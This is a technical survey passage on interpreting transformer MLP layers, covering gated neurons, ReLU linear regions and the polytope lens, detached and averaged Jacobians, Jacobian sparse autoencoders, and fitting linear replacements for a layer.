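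A gated neuron's two input weight vectors, w_gate and w_up, can be perpendicular and still test for the same concept, because each can have a similarity of 0.7 with a third vector halfway between them. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that promotes the word "well" when its readings along both vectors indicate that "well" is already a likely next word. In their sample of text, it was most active after "Oh". They call this double checking, and it makes the neuron more selective by excluding inputs that give only one positive reading. When w_gate and w_up have the same length, w_up + w_gate points halfway between them, so the effective input direction of these neurons corresponds to a single concept.

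Other neurons combine two distinct conditions. One such neuron promotes "when" if its gate reading shows that "when" is not yet a likely next word and its other reading shows that words about time are likely. An effective direction still indicates which inputs activate this neuron most, but it doesn't show that there are two conditions.

Another neuron in the same model depends on SiLU's dip below zero. Its output weights point away from "again". After a word like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative, so SiLU's output is slightly negative too. Since u is positive, the neuron subtracts its output weights, which makes "again" more likely. With ReLU, the effect would vanish. Earlier researchers often assumed that GELU and SiLU were essentially the same as ReLU.

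The evidence for these mechanisms is thin. The main case studies cover six neurons, all from the last layers, which Gerstner and Schütze chose because they expected them to be interpretable. They had not yet run ablations to test whether the neurons have the effects their weights suggest.

### Which analyses carry over

For every kind of MLP layer, a researcher can expand the linear steps before and after the neurons into paths. A gated layer requires two tables instead of one. W_gate W_E shows how each vocabulary token affects every neuron's gate reading, and W_up W_E shows how it affects the other reading. Each attention head also gets two tables. The layer types differ in what a researcher can do at the neuron itself.

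| Analysis | ReLU | GELU or SiLU | Gated with GELU or SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the layer as one affine map for a range of inputs | Exact while no neuron switches | Approximate, and best when pre-activations are far from zero | Fails for open gates, where the layer is roughly quadratic |
| Split an activation by fixing a multiplier | Exact total | Exact total | Exact total, but the split depends on which factor is fixed |
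| Use the derivative in place of the multiplier | Same number | Different number | Counts the product about twice when the gate is wide open |
| Describe a neuron by one input direction | Exact | Exact | Needs two directions, or one for each sign when the neuron is strongly active |

A gated layer with ReLU as its gate function falls between these cases. Each neuron outputs either zero or exactly gu, so the layer is exactly quadratic while no gate switches. Shazeer's version of this layer scored 1.645, within 0.012 of the best. But the open-weight families above use smooth gates, so even the quadratic description is only approximate for them.

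## Dividing a ReLU layer's input space into linear regions

With plain ReLU, an MLP layer is exactly affine (a linear map plus a constant) as long as no neuron switches on or off. To get around the nonlinearity, researchers can therefore divide the layer's possible inputs into regions where no neuron switches and interpret the map in each region. This gives an exact account of what the layer does to any single input. But a language model's layer has far too many regions to examine, and the maps in most neighbouring regions probably differ very little.

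### On/off patterns

For a given input x, write 1 for each neuron whose pre-activation is positive and 0 for every other neuron. This list is the layer's activation pattern at x. Its entries are ReLU's multipliers, so with D again standing for the diagonal matrix of multipliers,

MLP(x) = W_out D W_in x + W_out D b + b_out.

All inputs with the same pattern have the same D, so the layer applies the same matrix W_out D W_in to each of them and adds the same constant. This matrix is the layer's Jacobian, its table of partial derivatives, everywhere inside the region.

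The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. To see why, take two inputs x and y with the same pattern. At a point tx + (1 − t)y between them, neuron k's pre-activation is

t(w_k·x + b_k) + (1 − t)(w_k·y + b_k).

At any point on the line segment between two inputs with the same activation pattern, the value of w_k·x + b_k is a weighted average of its values at the two inputs. Those values are either both positive or both not positive, so neuron k stays in the same state along the whole segment. This holds for every neuron, so the pattern doesn't change. The regions are polytopes whose flat sides lie on the hyperplanes w_k·x + b_k = 0, where neurons switch state. A hyperplane is a line when the input has two dimensions and a plane when it has three. Some of the polytopes extend to infinity.

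Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂. If every output weight is 1 and there is no output bias, the layer computes a different affine function in each region.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 1 |
| on | on | off | x₁ + x₂ |
| on | off | on | 1 − x₂ |
| off | on | on | 1 − x₁ |
| on | off | off | x₁ |
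| off | on | off | x₂ |
| off | off | on | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |

The eighth pattern, with all three neurons off, is impossible because x₁ and x₂ cannot both be zero or less and still add up to at least 1.

Crossing one side of a polytope usually switches a single neuron on or off. This changes the layer's linear map by ±v_k w_kᵀ, where v_k w_kᵀ is the outer product of that neuron's output and input weights. The layer's output doesn't jump, because the neuron's pre-activation is zero at the boundary.

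*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines regions as the largest connected sets on which the network is affine, rather than by activation pattern. The two definitions usually agree. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Kording (2019) point out an exception in deeper networks, where an entire layer can be off for some inputs. Neurons in earlier layers may then switch on or off without changing the output, so several patterns share one affine map.

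### Counting the regions

The table has seven rows because three lines divide a plane into at most seven parts. The first line makes two parts. The second crosses the first, and each half cuts one part in two, making four. The third crosses both earlier lines, which divide it into three pieces, and each piece cuts one part in two, making seven.

The same argument works in d dimensions. When a new hyperplane meets n − 1 earlier ones, they divide it into pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. The pieces are themselves regions in a space with one dimension fewer, so

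R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

For hyperplanes in general position, meaning that none are parallel and no more than d meet at a point, the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With n = 3 and d = 2, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

The smallest GPT-2 model has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. A ReLU layer of this size can have about 4 × 10^748 regions, which is far fewer than the 2^3072 (about 6 × 10^924) conceivable patterns but still too many to list. The tokens in a training set of ten trillion could fall in at most 10^13 regions, so almost all regions never contain a real input. Listing only the regions that do may not help much, because the stream vector changes with the context. If nearly every token falls in its own region, the list would be about as long as the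 text.

A straight line between two inputs, however, crosses each hyperplane at most once, so it passes through at most 3,073 of this layer's regions. In networks with several layers, the limit is higher because the boundaries of later neurons bend where they meet those of earlier neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted the regions along lines from the origin through random training examples. In their fully connected networks, the count started close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training and then rose again.

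### Exact explanations for one region at a time

In a classifier built from ReLU layers, D can replace ReLU throughout the network. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, record the state of every hidden neuron for one input, replace each activation function with the linear piece in use, and multiply the layers together. Across all inputs, this gives a collection of linear classifiers, one per polytope, each followed by a softmax. A classifier's weights show how much each input feature counts toward each class. These weights describe the network's computation exactly, unlike explanations from a simplified copy of the network, and they are the same for every input in a polytope.

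Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, recover such weights from a model's outputs alone. Inside one region, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is an affine function of the input, with d + 1 unknown coefficients for d input features. The method queries the model at enough points near the input to produce more equations than unknowns. If the equations have a solution, it is the region's exact classifier with probability 1, because equations from points in different regions almost certainly contradict one another. Methods that fit a linear model to all points within a chosen distance lack this check, and no single distance suits every input, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to a region's boundary.

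Both methods explain one region at a time, and their explanations are useful only if the input features are meaningful. In a transformer, an MLP layer's inputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no particular meaning. Even if the inputs were meaningful, someone who understood one region would still have to find out how much of the explanation applies to the next.

### The polytope lens

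In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues tried to solve this by interpreting groups of polytopes. They wanted a better unit of explanation than neurons, which are often polysemantic, or directions, which they thought failed to account for nonlinearity. If a network were fully linear, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant would leave the predicted class unchanged. In the image classifier InceptionV1, this scaling changed the predicted class even though the direction of the activations stayed the same. For example, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar made the network label it a cheetah. A direction may therefore keep its meaning only within some range of lengths, which the view of features as directions doesn't specify.

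Black and colleagues identified each polytope by its spline code, a list of the on/off states of all neurons from one layer to a later one. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in only one neuron, so their maps should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of neurons whose states differ, is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network transforms two inputs. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps.

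To test whether such groups have a single meaning, Black and colleagues clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, treating each token of a text sample as a separate point. They judged most clusters to have one meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA strings or an emotional state. They then clustered GPT-2's spline codes, which leave out the size of each activation, and again found groups whose members had similar meanings. One early cluster contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Others were harder to name, including one they labelled "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

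These results are weak evidence for polytopes in particular. Nearby activations tend to have similar codes, so clusters of codes could look meaningful even if the boundaries between polytopes had no significance. Black and colleagues expected any algorithm that groups nearby activations or codes to produce clusters with a single meaning. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so its spline codes don't mark regions where the layer is exactly affine.

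In another experiment, Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from the activations of one GPT-2 layer and compared them with the clusters of codes. Like the clusters, the directions were largely monosemantic. Black and colleagues concluded that some feature directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, as the directions view would predict.

Black and colleagues measured boundary density in InceptionV1 by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the distance between their activations. In the trained network, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. This difference was small but statistically significant, grew toward the output, and was absent in an untrained network.

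They also expected a scaled activation to change class where it crossed many boundaries, which would have explained the cougar, but this mostly wasn't the case. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, so scaling an activation down crossed many of them. Scaling it up crossed fewer and fewer, yet the predicted class still changed. Boundary density may therefore indicate how far an activation can be scaled down before its direction changes meaning, but not how far it can be scaled up.

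Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Clustering assigns each input to one group, but an explanation based on features should be able to describe an input as several things at once. They suggested looking for features that combine within the codes, instead of only clustering the codes.

### Objections to regions as units of explanation

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* argues that the directions view never required the network to be linear, because a nonlinear layer can turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the circuit is the explanation of how. The commenter also argues that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, including one with random weights, so this alone doesn't show that polytopes help anyone understand a trained network. The comparison with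 the untrained network partly answers this objection, since training affected where the boundaries lie, but the effect was small.

Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's lead authors, replied to another reader that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes extend outward without limit and are essentially directions. He also agreed that layer normalization might favour directions in transformers. The argument from scaling is also weaker in transformers, because normalization largely undoes changes in the residual stream's overall length before the next layer.

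The usual reply to the objection that there are too many regions is to group them. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) clustered the affine maps of several networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For every network except a ResNet, as few as one or ten representative maps preserved much of the accuracy. But an ordinary linear classifier also does fairly well on MNIST, so this result is weak evidence that grouping would work for language models.

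The success of so few maps also supports a different objection, that many boundaries separate regions with nearly the same map. The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* cites Zhang and Wu's observation that networks trained in different ways can have similar accuracy but very differently shaped regions. It gives batch normalization and dropout as examples of common training techniques that increase the number of regions. The number of boundaries is therefore a poor guide to how nonlinear a network is. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) compares region density with a direct measure of nonlinearity in image classifiers. That measure was lower for networks trained on a wider variety of altered images, which should make them smoother, and higher for networks that had to fit noisier labels.

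One could instead weight each boundary by how much the map changes there. Sharkey suggested using the size of the difference between the matrices on either side, but he noted that it has no upper limit if a neuron's weights can be arbitrarily large. He considered this a major question to settle before polytopes could be really useful. Within a single ReLU layer, the difference is v_k w_kᵀ, so its size is easy to compute as the length of v_k times the length of w_k. That still doesn't show whether the change matters to later layers.

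GELU and SwiGLU layers pose a more basic problem because their neurons have no exact switching point. Black and colleagues point to work by Balestriero and Baraniuk that replaces each 0 or 1 in the code with a probability and averages the corresponding affine maps. GELU's multiplier can serve as this probability. But the probabilities change whenever the pre-activations do, so inputs no longer fall into regions that share a map. These soft codes also don't remove the product of two readings in a gated layer.

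Attention complicates only regions that span several layers. It changes which vectors reach an MLP layer, but not where that layer's boundaries are. Following regions through a whole transformer would require fixing the attention patterns and dividing the combined input space of all positions, and the result would hold only for those patterns. Black and colleagues left open how to extend their approach to attention.

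### Larger regions in language models

More recent studies of language models look for much larger regions, defined without the MLP's on/off patterns. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in 50 steps between the vectors that two prompts produce after the first layer. At each step, they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final vector had moved. For two prompts that continue "The house at the end of the street was" with "very" and "in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the jump as crossing from one stable region into another. The jumps grew sharper with training and model size, and did not appear in models with random weights.

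In Qwen2-0.5B, they also counted the last-layer gate readings whose sign differed between the two ends of such a path. There were typically hundreds or thousands, while the output jumped only once. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a sign change only approximates crossing a polytope boundary, but the result suggests that most individual boundaries have little effect on the model's output.

It is less clear what the stable regions represent. After a single layer, they might mostly reflect the most recent token, since the pairs of prompts with the gentlest changes consistently ended in the same token and the pairs with the sharpest changes ended in different ones.

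In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) derive their regions from where activations cluster. They fitted up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds to 100 million residual stream vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and, separately, Gemma-2-2B. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions of variation, so a vector's position within its cloud can carry information that a cluster label would lose. Some clouds cover a single word in different contexts, and others cover a broad theme such as films. Moving an activation toward a centre usually steered the model's output better than using features from sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of a few learned directions. The clouds are therefore useful for describing what the residual stream contains, but they don't explain how an MLP layer computes its output.

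Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, start from the unembedding matrix, where each vocabulary token has its own region. A token's region contains all final vectors z for which that token has the highest logit. If W_j holds the unembedding weights of token j and b_j is its bias, then

|z − W_j/2|² − (b_j + |W_j|²/4) = |z|² − (W_j·z + b_j).

The last bracket is the token's logit, so the token with the highest logit has the smallest value on the left. That value is the squared distance to a centre minus a weight, and Laguerre geometry assigns each point to the cell for which it is smallest. These cells are convex polytopes, but their boundaries mark where the top prediction changes, not where neurons switch on or off. There is at most one cell per token, and each cell is labelled with its token.

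To extend the labels to earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger first consider a model that reads a single token. Attention is then linear, so a ReLU model is piecewise linear, ignoring layer normalization. For models with smooth activation functions, they propose ReLU approximations with a small error on a given dataset. Closer approximations generally need more linear pieces, so the regions depend partly on the approximation chosen. When the model reads more tokens, attention to the additional tokens moves the vector from one region to another.

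Ma and Wolfinger's method labels a vector from a middle layer without listing any regions. It runs the vector through the remaining layers, with each position attending only to itself, and takes the top token as the label. They tried this on prompts with misleading context, such as a claim that Marseille and Lyon have swapped names followed by a question about where the Louvre is. Across four models and three target cities, the models' own top answers were correct at most 19% of the time. The label at layer 20 was correct 6% to 61% of the time, and in every case it matched or beat two other ways of decoding the same layer. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet used the regions to control a model's behaviour. Their method shows which token a vector leads to, but doesn't explain how the MLP layers produce it.

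## Replacing an MLP with its local linear map

A language model's ReLU MLP layer has too many linear regions to list, but studying a single input requires only the matrix W_out D W_in for the region containing that input. A GELU layer has no such regions, and two different matrices can replace this one. One approximates the change in output when the input changes slightly, and the other reproduces the output itself. They are easy to confuse because they differ only in the diagonal matrix D.

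### The Jacobian and the frozen-gate map

Write z = W_in x + b for the layer's pre-activations, and diag(v) for the matrix with the entries of v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If x changes by a small amount δ, the pre-activations change by W_in δ. Each activation then changes by about σ′(z_k) times the change in its pre-activation, so

MLP(x + δ) ≈ MLP(x) + W_out diag(σ′(z)) W_in δ.

The matrix in front of δ is the layer's Jacobian at x.

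The other matrix has each neuron's multiplier, σ(z_k)/z_k, where the Jacobian has its derivative. In terms of these multipliers, the layer's output is

MLP(x) = W_out diag(σ(z)/z) W_in x + W_out diag(σ(z)/z) b + b_out,

where the division is entry by entry. This is an exact equation. The matrix in front of x is the frozen-gate map, which becomes a fixed linear map once the multipliers σ(z)/z keep their values for this particular x.

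For ReLU, both diagonals contain the same zeros and ones. For GELU, the derivative equals the multiplier plus zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. This difference is zero at z = 0 and approaches zero far from it. Its size is largest at z = 1 and z = −1, where it reaches 0.242.

### A GELU neuron at z = 1

At z = 1, GELU's value is 0.841. The frozen-gate slope is 0.841/1 = 0.841, and the tangent slope is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. Both lines pass through the neuron's current state, (1, 0.841). The frozen-gate line is 0.841z, and the tangent line is 0.841 + 1.083(z − 1).

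| Pre-activation | True GELU | Tangent line | Frozen-gate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.300 | 0.421 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.242 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −1.325 | −0.841 |

The tangent is more accurate for the small step to 1.1. The frozen-gate line always passes through the origin, so it gives the correct output after removing the neuron's entire input, but not after removing only half of it. Neither approximation is useful at z = −1.

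A common mistake is to multiply the Jacobian by the input and expect the output. For this neuron, that gives 1.083 instead of 0.841, 29% too high. In a gated layer with open gates, the result is about twice the output, as in the earlier two-path example. The layer's frozen-gate map is W_down diag(σ(g)) W_up, and the Jacobian adds a second term, W_down diag(u ⊙ σ′(g)) W_gate, for the input's effect on the gate.

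The two maps can even give an effect opposite signs. At z = −1, the multiplier is 0.159 but the derivative is −0.083, because GELU is still falling toward its minimum there. Under the frozen-gate map, a path that raises the pre-activation therefore counts as raising the output, although a slight further increase in the pre-activation would lower it.

### Freezing a whole model

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies the frozen-gate idea to entire transformers. Elhage and colleagues had fixed attention patterns in models without MLP layers. Golden also fixes the nonlinear factors in the MLP and normalization layers, which makes the whole computation for one prompt linear.

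The method uses the software that normally computes gradients during training. One can instruct this software to detach a term, which means treating it as a constant when taking derivatives. Golden detaches the softmax output in each attention layer, the variance by which each normalization layer divides, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP layer. For a SwiGLU layer, that factor is the whole gate σ(g). The forward pass doesn't change, so the model makes the same prediction as before. The software then computes a Jacobian as usual, and because every nonlinear factor is now a constant, the result is the frozen-gate map of the whole model, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. Many open-weight models have no biases, so no constant terms remain and the final vector is

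y = Σ_i J_i⁺ x_i,

where x_i is the embedding of token i and J_i⁺ is that token's matrix. The same procedure gives Golden a linear equivalent for any single layer, attention module or MLP module.

An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports tests on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum above reproduced the models' final vectors with a relative error of about 10^−3 in 16-bit arithmetic and 10^−6 in 32-bit. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce them. In the final version, Golden reports an error below 10^−13 in double precision. The error comes from rounding, since it shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it would also hold for a model with random weights.

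Golden then examined the matrices with a singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value gives its strength. In every model tested, a few pieces were much stronger than the rest. Golden translated their directions into words by finding the nearest tokens. For Llama 3.2 3B, which continued the prompt with "most", the strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one". The input directions corresponded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "Golden", the words went from general bridge terms in the middle layers to places around San Francisco in later ones. The words for the early layers were unintelligible, and the lists for the middle layers also contained many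 fragments of computer code.

These readings are suggestive, but exact reconstruction gives little reason to trust any particular matrix, because infinitely many matrices map a given x to a given y. One of them, yxᵀ/|x|², has a single nonzero singular value and contains no information about the model beyond that one input and output. There is more reason to trust the detached Jacobian because it uses the model's own weights, but other matrices do too. In a gated layer, freezing u and the ratio σ(g)/g instead of σ(g) would reproduce the same output through W_gate rather than W_up, and the words decoded from the input directions could then be different.

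### Other inputs

The detached Jacobian is exact only at the input where Golden computed it. He writes that the matrix will be extremely different a short distance away in embedding space, so it has to be recomputed for each new prompt. He considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are always discrete tokens and there is little need to explore the space between them.

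But circuit analysis depends on comparisons between inputs. To test whether a model relies on the word "Marin", a researcher replaces it with another word and observes the result. The new prompt has its own detached Jacobian, and the original prompt's Jacobian doesn't predict it. The vectors that reach an MLP layer also aren't limited to a small set, and ablation moves them to unusual values.

With ReLU, the two local maps agree, but they can still mislead. The imaginary "Golden Gate" neuron fires only when both words are present, and then outputs 0.5. The local map predicts that removing "Golden", which contributes 1, would lower the output to −0.5, but the true result is 0. When only "Gate" is present, the neuron is off and contributes nothing to the local map. A researcher who looked only at that map would conclude that adding "Golden" has no effect, although it switches the neuron on.

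*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) finds a similar dependence on the input in very small networks with smooth activation functions. Moon multiplies the layers' Jacobians together and ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to the input and how strongly the output responds to them. At inputs where the activation functions flatten, the response to small changes shrinks and a different group of neurons ranks highest.

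In steering experiments, Golden took the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B's text about a trip to the Grand Canyon included a plan to hike a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Golden describes these as pilot results. They suggest that the matrix produces much the same concept whatever its input, which would make it useful for steering. It would also mean that the matrix captures what the model computed for one prompt better than it describes how the model would process another.

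### Features that make the Jacobian sparse

A local map of an MLP layer is also hard to read, because its rows and columns are coordinates of the residual stream. One can instead express the map in terms of the features that sparse autoencoders use to rebuild activation vectors. With one autoencoder for the layer's input and another for its output, each entry of the Jacobian measures how strongly one input feature affects one output feature. With ordinary autoencoders, most of these entries are well above zero, so each output feature depends on many input features.

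Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two autoencoders together and penalize them for these connections. Each autoencoder describes a vector with its k strongest features, usually 32. The training objective is

(error in rebuilding the input) + (error in rebuilding the output) + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|,

where J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the formula gives two ordinary autoencoders.

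With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only 32 features are active on each side, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. For the GELU layers that Farnik and colleagues studied, these entries are

J = E W_out diag(σ′(z)) W_in F,

where the columns of F are the directions of the active input features and the rows of E are the weights that detect the active output features. This is the Jacobian from the start of the section with a translation into features on either side. On the smallest model, training such a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

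Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In the largest model, λ = 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser and only slightly worsened the model's performance on the rebuilt activations. Automated interpretability scores for the features stayed about the same. Above λ = 1, quality fell, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. They also repeated the experiment on a model with random weights, whose Jacobian was less sparse to begin with. The penalty increased its sparsity less, which suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the trained model learned.

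A derivative describes small changes, so Farnik and colleagues checked whether it also predicts large ones. They lowered an input feature's activation by 1, where the median activation was 2.5, and measured the change in an output feature. In one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, the Jacobian entry predicted the size of this change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million input-output feature pairs. They also traced how output features respond as a single input feature varies over its whole range. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and then straight, and 2% had some other shape.

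This is much closer to linear than the single GELU neuron above. One feature probably moves each neuron's pre-activation only a little, and an output feature adds up the effects of many neurons, so the curvature of any one neuron matters less. Most failures occurred where lowering the input feature pushed an output feature below its threshold and switched it off. A GELU layer has no sudden jumps, so these thresholds probably come from the output autoencoder, which sets every feature outside the top 32 to zero.

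Each curve varies one feature and holds the others fixed, so the result does not show that the layer is linear in its features taken together. The product xy, for example, is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, yet its value depends entirely on their interaction. The slopes that Farnik and colleagues measured could likewise change when other features change, and this kind of interaction blocks path expansion. Their test also covers only features that are already active, not those that would become active in a different context.

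Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse computation, although they think it is a good approximation. They found pairs of strongly connected features generally interpretable but left a proper study of them to future work. Their method handles one MLP layer at a time, and they had not yet extended it to gated layers, though they expected doing so to be fairly easy.

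### The Jacobian lens

To get a linear map that applies to more than one prompt, one can average Jacobians over many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this for everything between a middle layer and the end of the model, including all the MLP layers on the way. If h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, the averaged matrix is

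J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where E denotes the average over positions t, the same or later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts. The Jacobian lens multiplies a middle-layer vector by J_ℓ, normalizes the result and applies the model's unembedding. This gives a ranked list of the tokens that the vector tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. A Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model is using the concept in that prompt. They use the ordinary Jacobian, which describes responses to small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole vector. The readout therefore measures which tokens a small change in that vector's direction would promote on average, and it doesn't reconstruct what the remaining layers computed.

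In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the last several layers, they closely match those of the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer vector, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens is most useful in the layers between. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the readouts included "arithmetic" at first, then "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers, they showed the next piece of the sentence it was copying.

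The researchers also tested whether these directions affect the model's behavior. They asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the lens direction for its choice with that of another item. The new item then reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then split each concept's full representation into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

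So some directions have much the same effect in most contexts, even after passing through many nonlinear layers. This does not establish how much of the layers' computation the average captures.

### What averaging removes

In a single ReLU layer, the effect of averaging is easy to calculate. Only the diagonal of zeros and ones changes between inputs, so the average Jacobian is

W_out diag(p) W_in,

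where p_k is the fraction of inputs on which neuron k is on. If the "Golden Gate" neuron fires on one token in 10,000, the average contains its connection at one ten-thousandth of its strength. On that token, the connection is at full strength, and on every other token it is absent. The average describes none of these cases. The same happens with GELU: the slopes at z = 1 and z = −1 are 1.083 and −0.083, and their average is 0.5.

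With several layers, the average of the product of their Jacobians can also differ from the product of their average Jacobians. Suppose two neurons in successive layers are each on half the time but never together. No signal passes through both, yet multiplying their average slopes would give 1/4. The Jacobian lens avoids this particular error because it multiplies the layers' Jacobians for each prompt before averaging.

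Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyze averaging in general. They point out that an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, and in four open-weight models its largest singular values did differ from those of individual Jacobians. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the averaged response into three factors,

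|Jv| = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v).

The first, a(v), is the average size of the response before any cancellation. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the responses point the same way across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). If a direction has a strong effect that reverses from one context to another, ρ_c is close to zero and the direction nearly disappears from the average. The lens therefore favors directions whose effects are large and consistent. None of the three factors depends on how much the model's activations vary along v, which would explain why the lens directions account for so little of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues checked their predictions in a toy transformer and in an idealized predictor, where they could control how consistent each direction's effects were.

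Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used an averaged Jacobian to skip 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. The top token of the result matched the model's actual output only 2% of the time, so the map was almost useless as a substitute for those layers. But it still carried some specific concepts. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", Italy was recoverable after the skip, even though the prompt never names it.

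In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times, Italy was present before and after the boundary between two runs, but the averaged map failed to carry it across, even though this map was better than Qwen's by overall measures. Wang and Reid think that each run turns its conclusions into a form close to output tokens, which the next run converts back nonlinearly. An averaged Jacobian can thus miss information that the model passes on.

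Researchers therefore have to be careful about dismissing directions that are weak in the average. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) found in *Shaped SAEs* that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian fall off quickly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They discard the weaker directions before training autoencoders, but caution that these directions may still matter in some contexts.

The average Jacobian is not generally the best linear approximation to a layer. By Stein's lemma, the two are equal when the inputs are Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues used this result to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximate least-squares fit. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Finding the best single linear substitute for an MLP layer requires fitting it to the layer's actual inputs and outputs.

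## How well one fixed linear map can replace an MLP

If one affine map could replace an MLP layer on every input, path expansion could continue through the layer. The map's matrix would be one more factor in each product, and every path would again run from a token to a logit. Researchers test such a map by fitting it to the layer's recorded inputs and outputs, substituting it for the layer, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

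### Fitting the map

Record the layer's inputs x_1, …, x_N and outputs y_1, …, y_N on some text. Regularized least squares then chooses the matrix W and constant b that minimize

Σ_i |y_i − W x_i − b|² + λ|W|²,

where |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The second term keeps W from growing very large along directions in which the inputs barely vary. No training is necessary, because the solution has a formula:

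W = S_yx (S_xx + λI)⁻¹ and b = ȳ − W x̄.

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the x_i and y_i, I is the identity matrix, S_xx = Σ_i (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ, and S_yx = Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ.

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the output's variance that the map reproduces on text it was not fitted to. A high R² can hide substantial nonlinearity. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z follows a standard normal distribution, the best straight line, 0.40 + 0.5z, has an R² of 0.73. Its slope equals the neuron's average derivative only because the input is Gaussian. On real activations, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the fitted map and the average Jacobian, compared with 0.98 on synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance.

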